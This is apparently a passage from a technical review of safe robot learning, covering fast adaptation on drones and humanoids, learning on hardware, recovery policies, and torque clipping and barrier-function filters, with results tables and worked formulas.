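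The team flew this policy on ten real quadrotors weighing 32 g to 2.4 kg. Switched on in mid-air while a drone was moving at 4.5 m/s, the policy brought it under control. It also coped with mixed two- and three-bladed propellers, and recovered after a blow tilted a drone past 90 degrees, though the drone lost height. Outdoors, it flew in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts up to 10 m/s. The paper gives no crash rate or motor temperatures, and the team did not push the larger drones to their limits because they might crash.

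Some of the drones oscillated slowly up and down. Their velocity readings came directly from an external motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 ms. They suspect that the policy estimates rotor strength from changes in velocity. Late readings would then give it a wrong estimate, and it would quickly adapt to the timing error.

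Quick adaptation also doesn't guarantee good control in conditions that training left out. RAPTOR trained on drones with thrust-to-weight ratios of at most five. On a simulated drone with a ratio of 12, the policy remained stable but made large height errors. It flew very well once the team limited the ratio to five. The A1's 12 kg payload shows that a policy can sometimes work well beyond its training range, but engineers can only find out how far by testing it.

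### Opening doors by touch

A robot can't tell much about its grip force from joint readings if its fingers have gears that outside forces can't easily turn. *TMA* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to open doors with round knobs. Its method, tactile-driven motor adaptation, adds force readings from four fingertips to the teacher-student training of RMA. The teacher receives properties such as the knob's friction and spring stiffness. The student estimates their combined effect 50 times a second from the last two seconds of readings.

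For each fingertip, the policy receives the force pressing into the knob, the angle of the total force, and the direction of the sideways force. The angle shows how close the finger is to slipping, since friction limits the sideways force a grip can bear. Turning a knob with a radius of 3 cm against a torque of 0.6 N·m takes 20 N of sideways force in total. To supply it without slipping, the fingers must press with a total of at least 20 N if the friction coefficient is 1, and at least 40 N if it is 0.5.

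The team tested each method ten times on each of four commercial knobs, with tape on the rims to increase friction. TMA opened the door most often on all four. With RMA, which had no touch readings, the hand drifted away from the knob. A simpler touch policy, which received only contact signals from the last three readings, often gripped the knob but struggled to open the door.

The hardware comparison doesn't separate the benefit of force readings from the benefit of a longer history. In simulation, a policy with two seconds of contact signals but no force values opened the door in 73.6% of runs, compared with 80.9% for the full method. The longer history may therefore explain much of TMA's advantage over the simpler touch policy.

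Chen and colleagues report results for grasping and opening doors, but not how often the fingers exceeded a force limit. The simulator capped each component of the touch signal at 20 N to suppress spikes, so the policy received the same reading for 20 N and 60 N. Performance fell markedly after damage to the fingertip pads. If worn pads have less friction, the hand has to press harder, and adaptation can't help once the necessary force exceeds what the fingers can produce.

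### Continuing to learn on the robot

Re-estimating a few numbers is much quicker than retraining a policy. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined a conventional drone controller with a learned model of wind forces:

$$\hat{f} = \phi(x)\,\hat{a}$$

The network $\phi$ describes how the force depends on the drone's motion $x$, and its weights stay fixed in flight. The coefficients $\hat{a}$ describe the current wind, and the controller adjusts them fifty times a second using the errors in the drone's position and in the predicted force. Software and communication add a delay of 15 to 30 ms.

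The team trained the network on 12 minutes of real flight in winds of up to 6.1 m/s, then tested the drone in winds twice as strong. The table gives its average distance from a figure-eight path:

| Wind | Conventional controller | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 cm | 6.3 cm | 2.9 cm |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 cm | 5.9 cm | 3.7 cm |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 cm | 8.2 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 cm | 10.1 cm | 8.7 cm |
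| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s | 28.2 cm | 10.3 cm | 6.9 cm |

The drone also flew through gates with about 10 cm to spare, mostly in a steady wind of 3.1 m/s. At 12.1 m/s, the average error alone would have used up most of that clearance, so larger momentary errors could have caused a collision.

Changing the policy itself takes longer and can make it less safe. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of a KUKA arm that had to reach a target and hold still. Adapting to each target took 100 attempts of up to ten seconds, or at most 17 minutes of motion. When trained only for reward, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the target and ran into its joint limits. When also trained to limit a safety cost, it kept that cost within the allowed amount on average, by slowing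 down near the target or keeping away from targets close to a joint limit.

One version also protected what the policy had learned in simulation by adding a penalty:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i - \tilde{\rho}_i)^2$$

Here $\tilde{\rho}_i$ is a network weight after simulation, $\rho_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ measures how much that weight mattered in simulation. Only the version with both this penalty and the safety cost improved the policy's combined reward and safety across all targets, but this version took longer to become safe when the original policy was poor. On a harder task with the real arm, it raised grasping success from 20% to 60% and eliminated collisions and limit stops in the final test, though the team trained only five policies. The method assumes that real changes fall within the randomized ranges and can't detect changes outside them.

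Legged robots can fall while they learn, so several recent methods limit how much training can change the policy. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) adapted a policy for a Unitree Go2 wearing human shoes. They froze the original network of about 190,000 weights and trained 5,600 new ones, which have no effect at first. Adaptation takes 30,000 steps, or ten minutes at the robot's control rate. In simulation, it reduced the fall rate with four other kinds of footwear from 55.4% to 6.3%. On a real Go2 commanded to walk backwards at 0.3 m/s, the policy reached 83% of that speed after adaptation, compared with 33% before.

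Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, limit how each layer of the network can change. In the smallest version, a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs gets 256 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. A recovery policy also protects the robot during training. In simulated and real tests of a Go2 jumping and trotting, they report that the method took 46.5% less training time than standard methods, with almost no safety violations. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), which draws on more than 100 training runs on an arm, a quadruped and a race car, also recommends updating the policy slowly.

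*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) warns that any initial drop in a humanoid's performance risks a fall or damage, and uses a robot arm to protect the humanoid as it learns. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) confines random exploration to a learned model, so the humanoid itself carries out the policy's commands without random variation. The paper still describes real-world data collection as risky, because those commands can be wrong.

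Learning from failures on hardware also requires the robot to fail. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes a humanoid's control program and revises it using records of real trials. One program succeeded in 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of real ones. Successive revisions raised the real success rate to 50%, 60% and 90%, with ten real trials per version. The robot therefore failed at least 18 times, although a robot can fail a task without exceeding a hardware limit.

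### Handing control to a recovery policy

A recovery policy takes over before the robot falls, then hands control back. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used one while quadrupeds learned new gaits. On a Unitree A1, the recovery policy took over if the robot's body was below 20 cm or above 30 cm, tilted by more than 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast.

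Returning control too soon can cause rapid switching. In simulation, the recovery policy therefore kept control until an approximate model predicted that the learning policy would stay out of the warning zone for a short time. Across four tasks, the method averaged 48.6% fewer falls than the alternatives. When the robot learned to walk with its feet close together, a longer prediction prevented more falls but left less time for learning:

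| Length of prediction | Falls during training | Steps under recovery control | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Making the recovery policy take over earlier reduced the reward more. When the team halved the permitted sideways and roll speeds, falls dropped from 335 to 275, but the reward fell from 1,575 to 677.

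The real A1 robot did not fall during 45 minutes of learning an efficient gait or 29 minutes of learning the narrow walk. It fell fewer than five times during 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. In that task, the recovery policy was still in control for about two thirds of the final steps.

On the robot, the team left out the prediction because it took too much computing, and instead let the recovery policy keep control for one second. They used a conventional controller for recovery because it worked better than a learned one. The hardware results therefore support taking over early with a reliable controller, but they don't test the model's predictions. The team counted falls but not motor overloads during recovery.

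### Clipping torque, capping speed and filtering commands

Torque clipping, which reduces excessive commands to the limit, acts at once and needs no model of the robot's surroundings. Whether it makes a robot fall can depend on how far the robot is leaning. Suppose a 30 kg humanoid leans forward from rest with its centre of mass 0.6 m above its ankles. Without taking a step, the ankles can push it upright only if

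$$\tau_{\max} > mgh\sin\theta$$

where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $\theta$ the angle of the lean. If the ankles can produce 30 N·m together, the robot can recover from a lean of up to 9.8 degrees. Clipping them at 20 N·m reduces this to 6.5 degrees. At 8 degrees, the clip protects the motors, but the robot falls unless it steps forward.

If training includes the clip, the policy can learn to step sooner. Even a clip that was absent from training doesn't always cause a fall, as simulated tests of the Booster K1 showed.

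A cap on joint speed can delay a recovery step. A hip that has to swing 0.6 rad in 0.15 seconds must average 4 rad/s, so with a cap of 3 rad/s the foot arrives 50 ms late. Capping the robot's walking or running speed instead, as the racing humanoid's software did when its electronics got hot, leaves the joints free to make a fast corrective step.

A barrier-function filter, such as the Unitree H1's optimiser, is more selective because it changes commands only as much as the limits require. The H1's rule for joint speed has a counterpart for distances:

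$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $h$ is the remaining margin, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a table, and $\alpha$ sets how fast that margin may shrink. With an $\alpha$ of 2 per second, a hand 25 cm from the table may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, but a hand 5 cm away at only up to 0.1 m/s.

But the filter calculates the margin from its own model. If the table is 3 cm closer than the model assumes, the hand can still be moving at 0.06 m/s when it makes contact. By the earlier impact formula, a hand with an effective mass of 3 kg and a contact stiffness of 50 N/mm would hit the table with about 23 N. Modelling errors also let some violations through on the real H1. Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified robot and found that the possible loss of performance grows with both the model's error and how far ahead it predicts.

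Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, for example when balance requires more torque than a motor is allowed to produce. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which limit takes priority, as they did with the hexapod's whole-body optimiser.

An override can also interfere with a policy that infers hidden conditions from its own commands. If clipping weakens a leg's push, the leg moves less than expected, much as it would under a heavier payload. The policy may then command more torque, which the clip removes again. Including the override in training would let the policy learn to distinguish clipping from a heavier payload. Engineers could also give the policy the torque actually applied, as the HRP-5P team did.
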